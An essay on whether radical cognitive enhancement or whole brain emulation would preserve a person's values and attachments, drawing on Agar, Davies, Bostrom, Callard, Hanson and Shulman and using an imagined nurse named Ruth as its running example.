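McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, explains Agar's central idea of transformative change, a change in someone's mind or body that causes and justifies a large shift in how she evaluates her own experiences, beliefs and achievements. Growing up is a good change of this kind. Agar's example of a bad one comes from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn human beings into "pod people", who keep their human memories but have no human emotions and want most of all to convert everyone else. They are glad they changed. Agar calls some transformative changes rationally irreversible, because a person who has gone through one may be unable to see that it was a mistake. A posthuman who was delighted with her new life might therefore still have chosen badly.

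For the nurse, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. She should judge a change by the values she has now, and not by the values it would give her.
2. She values particular people, experiences and achievements, and wants to go on caring about them.
3. Radical enhancement would probably make them seem trivial to her.
4. So by the standard she should use, it would probably cost her a great deal, even if she never felt the loss.
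5. By the same standard, what she would gain is worth less than it seems.
6. She therefore has a reason to refuse.

The reason is prudential, meaning that it concerns what is good for her rather than what is morally right. In 2010 Agar put the argument in terms of species. John Danaher, who writes about the ethics of technology, sets out this version in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011). On this version, members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for another, and radical enhancement would probably create a new species. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, thinks the argument works better without species. A young radical might dread turning into a ruthless capitalist like her father. She would still be human, but she has a reason to resist the change because her present ideals matter so much to her. The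 numbered version above follows Davies in relying on personal values.

Agar supports step 3 with a theory of memory, which Danaher describes in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In this theory, people store an outline of an event and fill it in when they remember it, using what they know and care about by then. Danaher was proud of having just cycled 120 kilometres, but after radical enhancement he might find the ride as forgettable as a walk to the shops. Perfect recall would not solve this problem for Ruth, since she could have every detail available and no wish to look at it.

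In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Agar's second book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, calls this speculative psychology and points out that enhancement might instead strengthen the associations that hold a life's memories together. Bostrom doubts that greater abilities would spoil simpler pleasures, noting that someone who has learnt to appreciate Schoenberg may still enjoy folk songs and even birdsong. These replies make step 3 possible but not probable. Agar thinks a possibility is enough. He appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can justify holding back.

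Danaher objects, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid death. Agar grants that a person in a car speeding towards a cliff should jump out, even though the jump might kill her. He would still prefer to survive with moderate enhancements, and he accepts that this argument doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse a much longer life.

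### Measuring by a human standard

Step 5 depends on a contrast between two ways of measuring enhancement. Under what Agar calls the objective ideal, a larger increase in a capacity is always at least as good for the person as a smaller one. The first 400 extra years of life may add more than the next 400, but extra years never make things worse. Under the anthropocentric ideal, which measures value by human standards, the benefit can peak and then fall. In Danaher's example, an extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life while an extra 500 might make it worse (*The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement*, Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014).

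The benefit can fall because capacities bring two kinds of good, a distinction Agar takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A chess player may win prize money, an external good that she could have got in other ways. She also experiences working out a plan over the board, an internal good that she can get only by playing. The main external good of Ruth's nursing is her patients' recovery. Its internal goods include winning a frightened man's confidence and noticing that something is wrong before she can say what. An enhanced Ruth who could diagnose the whole ward from the doorway would save more patients, but would no longer need the skills she used to be proud of. Agar would welcome the diagnoses, but he denies that people must radically enhance themselves to get them.

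McBain also thinks people value achievements they can imagine from the inside. Anyone who has kicked a ball, he says, can imagine a little of what it is like to be Lionel Messi, but not what it is like to be a robot with superhuman abilities.

But posthuman activities would presumably have their own internal goods. The reviewer suggests that people brilliant enough to find our hardest problems boring would look for harder ones. Danaher makes the related point that someone can accept the objective ideal and still count internal goods. Agar's best answer is that these new goods mean nothing to the nurse yet and she should choose by her present values, so much of the argument depends on step 1.

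### What a shared history is worth

Step 2 is most convincing for relationships. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could destroy it to make a better one, such as a finer statue from the same stone. Davies argues that most people already think this way about those they love. Someone who would drop a friend for a wittier and kinder one has not understood friendship. People in committed relationships want to be with their own partner even if someone else might be better company, partly because of what the couple have been through together.

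So even if the enhanced Ruth had friends wiser than her brother, they would not make up for her losing interest in him. A new friend could not have shared a bedroom with her, or been the only member of the family who still spoke to her after she left the chapel. The history alone may not keep a relationship going. Davies thinks people usually also need some prospect of enjoying it again. But two friends who have drifted apart can still look back on their friendship with affection. Davies thinks it would be much sadder if one of them came to find the friendship meaningless.

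Agar expects a couple to grow apart whether one of them is enhanced or both are. An enhanced woman would tire of the pastimes she shared with her unenhanced husband, and her love for him might become more like an adult's love for a child. If both became far more intelligent, their interests would probably take them in different directions. Davies finds this last prediction poorly supported. A couple who love Bach may both move on to music that no human could follow, but both will probably still love music. Even an unequal couple could share food, travel, sex and conversation.

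Bostrom's description of becoming posthuman gives Agar some support. The person he describes feels a deeper warmth for those she loves, but she also stops spending her weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and finds new friends for more serious conversations. This happens while her abilities are still within the human range, and Bostrom presents it as an improvement by any reasonable criteria. Her old friends might disagree. If Ruth stops caring about her brother, her contentment does not compensate him for the loss.

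None of this obliges anyone to refuse enhancement. As Davies says, some people do not regard their relationships as central to who they are, and others dislike who they are and would welcome a change. The argument also applies only to very powerful enhancements, which are likely to bring very large benefits. Those benefits may outweigh the loss in the cases where Agar fears it most.

### Outgrowing things without regret

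Adults do not grieve for the toys they would have been horrified to lose as children. If the nurse's attachments are like those toys, she has no reason to protect them.

Some interests matter only while someone has them. In Bostrom's example, people need sleep now, but this gives them no reason to refuse to become someone who doesn't need it. Other interests, which he calls categorical, give a person reason not to change in ways that would remove them. The nurse's love for her brother seems categorical. She wants more from seeing him than to satisfy a craving, and a pill that removed the craving would horrify her. A six-year-old may feel just as strongly about a toy rabbit, so strength of feeling cannot distinguish the two kinds of interest.

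Agar separates them by the stage of life at which a person has them. In his view, adults have the capacities to make final decisions about their own lives, and children are still preparing for this. This is why responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however well she argues. Agar admits that growing up is "a bit tragic", but he thinks it would be unwise to take a pill that kept someone a child for ever, because she would never develop mature interests.

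He then concedes that if the nurse expects to be radically enhanced, her present choices are like a child's, and she should judge them by what the later, better-informed Ruth would think. If she does not expect it, she can ignore what that Ruth would think. Danaher suspects that Agar has defined adulthood as the stage after which nobody should want their values to change, which comes close to assuming his conclusion. He also doubts that any one period of a healthy person's life should have authority over the rest.

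Giving later selves authority causes trouble if enhancement never ends. Each improved Ruth would be waiting for the next, and none could make a final decision about her life. Davies compares this to an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Some people will sit down at the entrance and others may walk forever, but most can choose a good spot and stop, even if the choice is a little arbitrary. Agar replies that stopping at ordinary human adulthood is better than stopping somewhere further along. Davies disagrees, because the benefit comes from having a settled period, at whatever stage. That seems right, but it does not reassure someone who is already settled and would have to give up her present loves to reach the next settled period.

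The other difficulty for Agar is that the later self may be right. The reviewer notes that white segregationists in the American South also saw racial integration as a radical threat to their most important values. If a drug could have freed one of them from his prejudice, he could have used every step of Agar's argument to refuse it. Agar can reply that his argument is about prudence and that the segregationist had overriding moral reasons to change, but presumably the change would have been good for the man as well.

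Bostrom points out that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He considers those living with paraplegia the better judges because they know what the life is like. However, their testimony is persuasive partly because the injury leaves their judgement intact. They can say what they miss, and others can check it against their own experience. Pod people cannot step back and assess their new values in this way. The later Ruth's approval would be more persuasive if she could explain what the nurse had loved about her brother, in terms the nurse would accept, and why it no longer moved her.

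### Moderate steps over many generations

Danaher asks why the change could not be gradual, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. Agar answers that dementia is also gradual, and that people are right to want to prevent it. Davies imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years their marriage gradually becomes a convenient display for voters, and by the end both think their early love was naïve. Neither regrets the change, but if they had foreseen it at the start, they would have had strong reasons to avoid it. A slow change gives partners time to influence each other, which may make a loss less likely, but it does not make the loss smaller if it happens.

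Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes spreading the change over many lives instead of one. Each generation would receive only a moderate enhancement. Once that had become normal, the next generation could decide whether to add another. Suppose each step raises some ability by 15%. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, the ability would be about 16 times its starting level, although no generation would have exceeded its parents by more than 15%.

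Brennan adds restrictions to ensure that nobody goes through a radical change personally:

- The effect of a person's enhancements must be moderate compared with her own baseline.
- Doctors take the baseline when she is about two or older.
- Some enhancements must come before birth or in the first years of life, so that they do not count as a change from the baseline.

The justification for starting so early is that a very young child has only a rudimentary identity and no considered values to lose. People on average remember nothing from before their third birthday. This answers Agar well, since his argument concerns people who already have values, but it doesn't show that early enhancement has no effect on the values a child develops. The patients whose brains were injured in infancy had no settled values either, and the injury still affected the values they later formed.

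Weak transhumanism offers little to Ruth, who is already forty, because its rules would limit her to a moderate enhancement. Brennan makes one exception, for people who refused enhancement while society moved on and later want to catch up. They could choose a radical change after a full assessment and informed consent, much as some countries handle voluntary euthanasia. Brennan concedes that Agar's worry still applies to adults by describing this as a choice to "psychologically euthanise" oneself.

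Brennan also accepts that humanity would lose something. The people of 2600 might take no more interest in us than we take in *Homo erectus*. But no individual would have stopped caring about anyone, because none would have lived through the whole change. Whether this is better depends on what was wrong with Ruth's indifference. Brennan's scheme avoids the problem if it was that she had stopped loving her own brother, but only makes the process slower and more orderly if it was that nobody would be left who cared about nurses and harbour towns.

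### Holding a later self to a promise

Danaher compares the nurse's position to that of someone deciding whether to start smoking. She wants to be healthy in thirty years, but she knows that once addicted she will want cigarettes more than health. Her future self is therefore an opponent. She can refuse to start, which corresponds to refusing enhancement, or she can limit what her addicted self will be able to do. Parfit's young Russian limited his older self in this way when he signed away his future estates and made his wife promise never to let him take them back.

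Suppose the husband, now middle-aged, asks her to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it, but Parfit thinks she might reasonably regard herself as still bound. She made the promise to a young man with ideals that her husband no longer has, and doing what he now asks could seem to her a betrayal of the man she married. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people. If we accept her reasoning, values that a person has abandoned can still have a claim on others.

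The arrangement suits the Russian because his ideal is about land, which a legal document can give to the peasants whatever he later feels. The nurse could set up a trust for her brother's family, with a trustee who had promised to ignore the later Ruth's objections. But she also wants to go on loving her brother, which a trustee can't do for her.

Binding a later self also protects bad ideals as effectively as good ones. At twelve, Ruth might have asked the chapel's elders to hold her to its teaching for life, and she would have been as sincere as the Russian. And if the Russian changes his mind because he has discovered that moneylenders will take the land from the peasants within a year, keeping the promise would defeat its purpose. His wife has to tell whether he has learned something or stopped caring, which is hard even between two people of similar intelligence. Ruth's trustee might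 face a mind that could give many reasons for any change, most of which the trustee could not follow.

Bostrom's Mr Bloggs has a commitment to his wife, who does not want him to become posthuman. That commitment applies before any change takes place. Mrs Bloggs could release him by changing her mind, and he would still be the man who cared about the commitment. Bostrom says someone might also make a similar commitment to himself, for instance by solemnly swearing never to acquire posthuman abilities. Mr Bloggs might also have moral reasons to keep his commitment to his wife even if breaking it were better for him.

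Bostrom's claim that posthumans could keep most human commitments is plausible for commitments to carry out projects. If Ruth has promised to pay for her niece's education, a more capable Ruth will keep that promise more reliably. The claim is less plausible for a commitment to care about someone. A posthuman Ruth could manage her brother's medicines perfectly, remember every birthday and feel nothing for him, and he could fairly say that she had not kept her promise to care about him. On Davies's version of Agar's argument, anyone whose deepest commitments include loving particular people is at least partly in Mr Bloggs's position. If that is right, Agar and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely enhancement is to destroy such love.

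### Williams's two demands

The English philosopher Bernard Williams approached the question through boredom. *The Makropulos Case* (1973) is named after a Czech play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has drunk an elixir of life. She is 342 but stopped ageing at 42. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has grown cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies.

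Williams thought that what he called categorical desires give people a reason to go on living. A woman who wants to finish a book, or to see her children grow up, has a reason to stay alive to do it. Many other desires are conditional on being alive. If I am going to be here next year, I would rather not have toothache, but that gives me no reason to be here. Williams therefore set two conditions that any promise of a very long life must meet. The person who lives it must be me, and the life must be suitably related to the aims I now have in wanting to survive at all.

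The case of the indifferent Ruth assumes that she meets the first demand. She appears to fail the second, because the nurse wanted to live partly for her brother's sake and the Ruth of 2600 has no interest in him. Williams believed that every endless life would eventually fail. If Elina's character stays the same, she runs out of things to want. If it keeps changing, her later life may have nothing to do with the aims that made her want to go on. Enhancement gives Ruth new abilities, and so activities that Elina never had, which makes her less likely to run out of things to want but more likely to lose the connection to her original aims.

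Williams's second demand leaves room for someone who hopes simply to acquire new desires and satisfy them, as long as she can see how those desires could be hers, given her present character. A nurse who loves looking after people can understand how she might come to love medical research. But if the Ruth of 2600 spends her centuries on something that no human can describe, the nurse cannot see how she might come to want it, and Williams would say that she has no reason of this kind to look forward to it.

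In *Humanity's End*, Agar argued that a very long life could separate people from what they love even if their values stayed the same. He assumed that death is worse the more good life it takes away, so the expected loss from an ordinary outing grows with life expectancy. Suppose a trip to the cinema carries a one in ten million risk of death. For someone with 40 years left, the average loss is about two minutes of life. With 1,000 years left it is 53 minutes, and with 10,000 years it is nearly nine hours. Agar concluded that people who did not age would stay at home. Davies replied that people are poor at reasoning about small risks, and that curing ageing would not change this. That reply works for someone who has only stopped ageing, but Ruth's reasoning has improved too, so she may do the calculation every time her brother invites her out.

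### Choosing what nobody can preview

The textbook method of rational choice is to estimate how good each possible outcome would be for you, multiply that by its probability, and add up the results. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this method cannot work for some choices. Some experiences teach people what something is like when nothing else could, and some also change what people care about. Having a first child often does both. Paul's imaginary example is the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love it and that no human could understand why, but they are judging it by the preferences they have as vampires.

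The nurse has the same problem. She might value an ordinary life at 60 out of 100, but she has no number for a posthuman life, and better odds of surgical success would not give her one. She also doesn't know whether to use her own scale or the later Ruth's. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) conclude that choosing certain enhancements rationally may be impossible in principle, because a rational choice requires enough substantial information and a transformative experience makes that information unavailable beforehand. One of them writes on Practical Ethics that this conclusion would be embarrassing for advocates of enhancement, who typically present enhancement as a paradigm of rationality.

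The argument may prove too much, since by the same reasoning hardly any first-time parent has chosen rationally. One could accept that, or say that a person needs less information than Lyreskog and McKeown suppose. But a couple deciding whether to have a child can at least observe other families and ask parents who regret it, while the first posthuman would have no one to ask. Paul herself suggests that people can choose a transformative experience for the sake of discovery, to find out what it is like and who they will become. The nurse could reasonably do this if she wanted the discovery more than she wanted to be sure of still loving her brother.

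The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a different solution. People often acquire a value by working towards it while they only partly hold it, rather than by making one decision and waiting for the result. Callard calls this aspiration. At twenty, Ruth may have gone into nursing for the wage, with a vague sense that the older nurses saw something in the work that she was missing. She awkwardly copied how they sat with dying patients, and after some years she cared about what they cared about. When she started, she could state only part of her reason for becoming a nurse, and she could understand the rest only later.

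Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, discusses a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values I already have, I have only worked out what I was committed to, not created anything new in myself. If it does not follow from them, it seems to be something that happened to me. Callard's solution is to let the later self set the standard. Someone who joins a gym because she already values health is applying a value she has, whereas an aspirant is trying to live up to a person she does not yet fully understand. She judges her attempts by how close they come to what that person would do.

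This view has something in common with Agar's, though it seems to contradict his first step, that the nurse should choose by her present values. Agar also gives the later self authority over people who are already becoming her, and Callard gives it only to a self that the aspirant is already working towards. Neither would decide whether someone should become a pod person by whether pod people are satisfied.

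To aspire to a value, the nurse needs some grasp of it, even a poor one, because she has to notice when she is getting closer. A beginner in a music class can hear a little of what the teacher hears, and the teacher can correct her. If a value needed concepts too complex for any human brain, the nurse could not tell progress from random change, and nobody could correct her. She might want to value whatever a wiser mind would value, but then she would be deferring to a judge and not yet learning to care about anything in particular.

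Ruth could perhaps get there in stages. A small increase in ability would let her glimpse values just beyond her reach, and she could work towards those before taking the next step. Each Ruth would aspire to become the next. But the nurse she started as would have aspired only to the first few, and would understand the last no better than before the process began. The technology might also make the work unnecessary. Callard distinguishes aspiring to a value from ending up with one, as a person ends up with an ulcer or an inheritance. An implant that made Ruth care about something overnight would be more like the inheritance, even if she had asked for it.

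But the nurse can aspire to much of what she might want from enhancement. She may know that she is impatient with her brother when he repeats himself, and remember that their mother never was. She cannot yet feel what her mother felt when listening to him, but she has seen it often enough to recognise it in herself if it came.

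## A brain copied into a computer

Engineers could copy Ruth's brain instead of altering it. They would preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices, scan them, and build a computer model that sends the same signals as her neurons did. The scan would destroy the original. Researchers call such a model a whole brain emulation, or "em" for short.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) forecasts how brain emulations, or ems, would live. He assumes that ems become cheap before other kinds of AI reach human level, and then applies standard economics and social science. His ems start with the memories and mental habits of the people they were copied from. They live mostly in virtual reality and work long hours for little more than the cost of their hardware.

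Moving into a computer would change the material that runs Ruth's mind, let other people edit her, and probably take away her body. Each of these changes could damage different traces.

### An exact copy

An exact copy of Ruth would love her brother, because whatever made her love him would be in the copy too. The copy would also have her need for company and the effects of having nursed before she read any moral theory. All of these would still depend on Ruth's past, because a different childhood would have given the engineers a different brain to scan. This is true whether the copy is Ruth, as the pattern view holds, or a different person, as on the view that a person is the matter of her brain.

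*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but the diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either remember it or say that it couldn't.

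A model trained on Ruth's diary would carry traces of her life, since a different life would have produced a different diary. But it would miss whatever she left out, which might include her fear of being alone. It could also express love for her brother without containing anything that worked the way her love did. In a new situation, such as a quarrel over their mother's house, it might respond in a way Ruth never would have.

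Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, asked people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival where the brain stores long-term memories. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that it stores them mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than in finer molecular detail. Ruth's attachments are probably there too, if they depend on learning as memories do. Zanichelli and colleagues set a higher minimum for an emulation: a complete map of the connections, many types of cell, the chemical systems that alter how whole circuits respond, and connections that can grow and disappear with experience. A copy whose connections could not change in this way would be unable to learn, so it would keep the nurse's values forever.

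### A copy without a body

Hanson's ems don't have to suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or pain. They reproduce by copying, so they don't need sex either. He thinks some might have the desire for it suppressed, but he expects most to want sex and lasting relationships.

Losing the body would affect Ruth's drives first. The copy would have the brain circuits for hunger, but no empty stomach to set them off. Her attachments are less at risk. Her body helped form the bond with her brother, through years of shared meals and the panic she felt when he got lost, but by forty the effects of those experiences are stored in her brain. The Iowa patients injured as adults likewise kept the social knowledge that their emotions had helped them acquire. A copy who is never hungry might therefore still want Sunday dinner with her brother. But those patients often failed to act on what they knew, so she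 might instead remember why the dinners mattered and feel no particular urge to go.

A copy of a child would lose more, because she would leave her body before she had finished learning from it. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be of young people, who learn more easily. If so, later ems could carry weaker traces of human bodies than the first ones.

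Engineers could supply the missing signals with a simulated body, and Zanichelli and colleagues include roughly the whole body in their minimum. Someone would then have to decide how strong to make each signal. The economist Bryan Caplan, criticising Hanson's book on Econlib, asks why the owners of ems would not bring back hunger and pain as threats. Hanson thinks pain is a poor motivator for skilled workers, since employers today rarely use it. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, which the slave labourers of Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union could not do.

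Engineers could also control how the copy ages. The living Ruth will go through menopause and grow frail, and either might change what she cares about. Engineers could keep the copy's hormones as they were when Ruth was forty. In this respect, the copy could stay closer than the living Ruth to the woman she was at that age.

### Losing the ability to change

Hanson holds that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to a particular environment, become less flexible with experience, so an em's mind would age even if its body never did. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he gives an em a useful career of "perhaps a subjective century", meaning a century as the em experiences it. In his summary of the book, he allows a few centuries. A typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a subjective century takes about five weeks. At the end of its career, the em can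 no longer compete with younger ones and retires to a slower speed.

An inflexible brain would tend to keep its old values, because experience can change a value only if the brain can still change in response. In the toy fading process, the gap between Ruth and a stranger shrank by 10% every decade. The table compares that constant rate with two ways the rate could fall as the two minds age.

| Share of the difference removed in each successive decade | Left after 100 years | Left after 500 years |
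| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% every time | 35% | 0.5% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the decade) | 74% | 63% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 81% | 81% |

If the rate halves every decade, about 81% of the original difference is permanent. In the middle row, the difference eventually disappears, but after five centuries it has shrunk by little more than a third. A mind therefore becomes path dependent if the rate falls fast enough, even though nothing reinforces its early values as the urn does.

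It is less certain that values become rigid along with skills. An em who can no longer learn new software might still change her mind about her family. In the large Australian and German panels, the rank-order stability of personality fell after about 50, which one would not expect if people simply became more rigid with age. Human data also stop at about a century of life, roughly when Hanson's ems start to retire.

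Stiffness would also be a problem for anyone who wanted Ruth to keep growing. Radical enhancement requires a mind that can still learn a great deal, so engineers would have to restore her flexibility, perhaps by some digital equivalent of dissolving the nets around her neurons. That could release her old values along with her old habits of work. Hanson's forecast offers her a choice between remaining the nurse in a slow retirement and staying useful at the risk of becoming someone else. (An employer would have a cheaper option, which is to start again from a younger copy.)

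### Editing a copy

Hanson expects ems to remain recognisably human, even though they are files and files are easy to alter. His reason is that brains are complex and poorly understood. Engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, just as a clerk can photocopy a page in a language she can't read. But Hanson assumes that without that understanding, they could make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an evolved brain.

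A commenter on Caplan's article could not imagine anyone emulating a brain without first understanding it far better than we do now. Hanson had pointed out that nobody knows of a part of the brain that is responsible for self-awareness and could be removed while the rest kept working. The commenter replied that scientists would have an endless supply of brain emulations to experiment on.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how such experiments could work. An experimenter makes thousands or millions of copies of an em and alters their software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of the altered copies are impaired or mentally ill. The experimenter keeps the few that perform better, deletes the others, and repeats the process with the best of them. Experimenters could find useful edits this way without knowing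 why they worked, so ignorance about the brain may protect Ruth for less time than Hanson supposes. Shulman also argues that competition could force ems to accept edits that risk insanity or a change of values, because those who refused would fall behind. The eventual result could be a population that earlier humans and ems would have considered worthless.

Edits chosen to make Ruth more productive would target only the traces that affect her work, regardless of how much she cared about each one. Her fondness for the harbour doesn't affect her work, so it might last through a thousand edits unless one of them happened to damage it. The patience she learned on the ward is useful and would probably stay. The grief that slowed her down for a month after her brother's death would be an obvious thing to remove.

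### How far an unedited em could change

Even without edits, Ruth's values might change a good deal. Hanson argues that human culture allows people to hold a very wide range of values, with no obvious limit, and that ems would inherit this plasticity. He also argues that people's attitudes differ from their ancestors' mostly because their circumstances do, and that people mistake this for moral progress. He expects poverty and competition to push ems back towards the attitudes of farming societies. In his scenario, successful ems tend to be religious, and they don't regard the end of a short-lived copy as a death. Ruth left the chapel at nineteen, but a few decades among such ems might make her devout again.

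Caplan thinks Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. He finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as those in modern fiction, and ancient Roman historians at least as easy to follow as modern ones. If human nature has stayed much the same through such different societies, it might also do so in a computer. This evidence is weak by itself, since the old books people still read are mostly ones that still make sense.

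The two economists may partly be talking about different things. In a talk in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Hanson separates the values that decision theory treats as fixed from the looser things people often call values, such as their faction's positions or the symbols they rally around. A Roman senator and a modern nurse could disagree about slavery, religion and honour, yet both love their families and dread humiliation. If that love and dread come from human nature and most of the rest comes from society, an unedited Ruth would keep her drives in any em city, but her opinions would depend much more on her neighbours.

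### Selection among copies

A population's values can change even if no individual's do. Suppose engineers have saved two versions of Ruth from different years. The first leaves work on time to ring her brother, and the second usually stays late. Employers prefer the second and copy her 5% more often in every round. If the two versions start out equally common, the second outnumbers the first by a factor of 1.05 to the power *n* after *n* rounds.

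| Rounds of copying | Late workers for each early leaver | Late workers' share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 50 | 11 | 92% |
| 100 | about 130 | 99% |

Suppose the first version gives her brother's interests a weight of 8 out of 10, and the second gives them 4. The average across all copies falls from 6 to just over 4 in 100 rounds, even though no copy has changed her mind. A survey of the whole population would suggest that the Ruths had grown colder, but a study that followed individuals would find no change in any of them. Public opinion can shift similarly when younger generations replace older ones, but among ems it could happen very quickly. If a round takes one working day and the copies run a thousand times faster than humans, 100 rounds take less than two and a half hours.

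Starting with few late workers only delays the result. If one copy in a thousand is a late worker at first, late workers make up 12% of the population after 100 rounds and about 95% after 200. This resembles Page's urn in which one colour always wins because its reinforcement is stronger. History still matters in one way, because employers can only copy versions that somebody has already scanned or edited.

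Hanson expects selection to be severe. He calls all the copies of one human a clan, and thinks the 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages. Those clans would come from about one in eight million people alive today, and the childhoods of the rest would hardly affect the working population. He describes the winners as smart, conscientious, agreeable and usually married. Caplan thinks they would be the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. On his view, each em could have values that some real human once held, and the population could still be nothing like humanity.

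Selection can also keep values stable. Copies of Ruth would normally diverge as they had different experiences. Shulman points out that they could avoid this if each agreed to be deleted after a short time and replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related ems who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some ems might accept deletion because, following Parfit, they think a nearly identical copy gives them what matters in survival. Others might accept it as a soldier might accept dying for her country, provided that another copy took up their commitments.

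Superorganisms would be very productive, since every short task could go to a copy of Ruth saved when she was most alert. Shulman therefore expects them to dominate an unregulated market. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one trusted person and regularly restore them to their saved state, which would protect a liberal constitution or a totalitarian regime equally well. The values that person held on the day of the save could then last as long as the file. If engineers happened to save Ruth the morning after she quarreled with her brother, every copy would start work angry with him.

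### Choosing whom to copy first

If an em starts with its donor's values, it matters who the donor is. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, expect the first em to become superintelligent, and compare choosing its donor to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. They assume that the em begins as an exact replica of the donor, including the donor's value system, and that its own experiences shape it from then on.

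Feygin and colleagues would advertise worldwide for volunteers between 21 and 65, and exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence. They would then use questionnaires to measure the applicants' values on a standard list of ten types. The best candidates would care about the welfare of all people and of those close to them, and would have little interest in power or tradition. The finalists would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that the staff could see how they behaved when they weren't trying to impress anyone. Feygin and colleagues would also like the donor to know about AI safety, and would prefer to copy a team of AI safety researchers at once in case one emulation went wrong.

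Ruth might do well in the final stage, but choosing her would help only while her values lasted. At the constant rate of fading in the earlier table, half of the difference between her and a worse candidate would disappear in 66 subjective years, which is 24 days at a thousand times human speed. If her mind stiffened quickly, most of the difference would remain. Feygin and colleagues themselves think it highly probable that an em that cannot die would eventually turn malicious. If they are right, choosing a kind donor would mostly just delay this.

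Shulman also suggests selecting and testing early ems for benevolence, and his saved states could prevent their values from drifting afterwards. Neither proposal can test a donor in the position she would occupy. Ruth has been patient with people who were roughly her equals and could report her to the hospital. Observing her in a shared house, however long, would not show how she would treat people who think a thousand times more slowly than she does and cannot stop her.

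### Whether it would count as revival

McKenzie and colleagues also asked whether an emulation, done as well as possible, would revive the person. They invited 46 people working in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. Sixteen at least leaned towards yes, five at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. Most had firm opinions, with 13 mostly or fully expecting revival and four mostly or fully rejecting it.

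These were speakers at a biostasis conference and their contacts, so they were probably more optimistic than most people. Philosophers are less optimistic about a similar case, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds a perfect replica elsewhere. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40% of philosophers called this death and 35% called it survival.

One respondent observed that a faithful copy would keep its original's opinion about whether a person survives emulation. The copy would wake up delighted if the original had looked forward to emulation, or distressed if the original had thought it was death. If Ruth had believed that emulation kills, her copy would love her brother just as she had, but might feel obliged to tell him that his sister was dead. The copy's testimony would therefore show only what the original had believed.

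### From a fly to a human brain

As of early December 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, and the most advanced work concerns fruit flies. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a demonstration the company released in March. Its engineers connected a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons, based on the wiring of a real fly's brain, to a virtual body. The program passes signals between the two every 15 milliseconds. The fly stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust lands on it, and eats when it reaches virtual food.

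The model leaves out most of what would matter for values. Eon Systems says that learning, hormones and internal states are largely missing. A real fly, for example, responds differently to the same taste when it is hungry. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the virtual fly cannot form a memory.

The company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* disputes this. The virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. Even random signals can produce fly-like behaviour in such a body. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that an upload would have to carry the memories of one particular fly. Similarly, if a copy of Ruth had a virtual face with software for warm smiles, her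 brother could easily overestimate how much of her the copy preserved.

In September an international team published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons, took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to make, and is the largest of a whole brain so far. It is also the first to include a fly's brain and nerve cord joined by an intact neck. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ from their female counterparts, yet these help produce very different behaviour in the two sexes. A copy of Ruth that was 95% accurate could therefore still want different things than she did.

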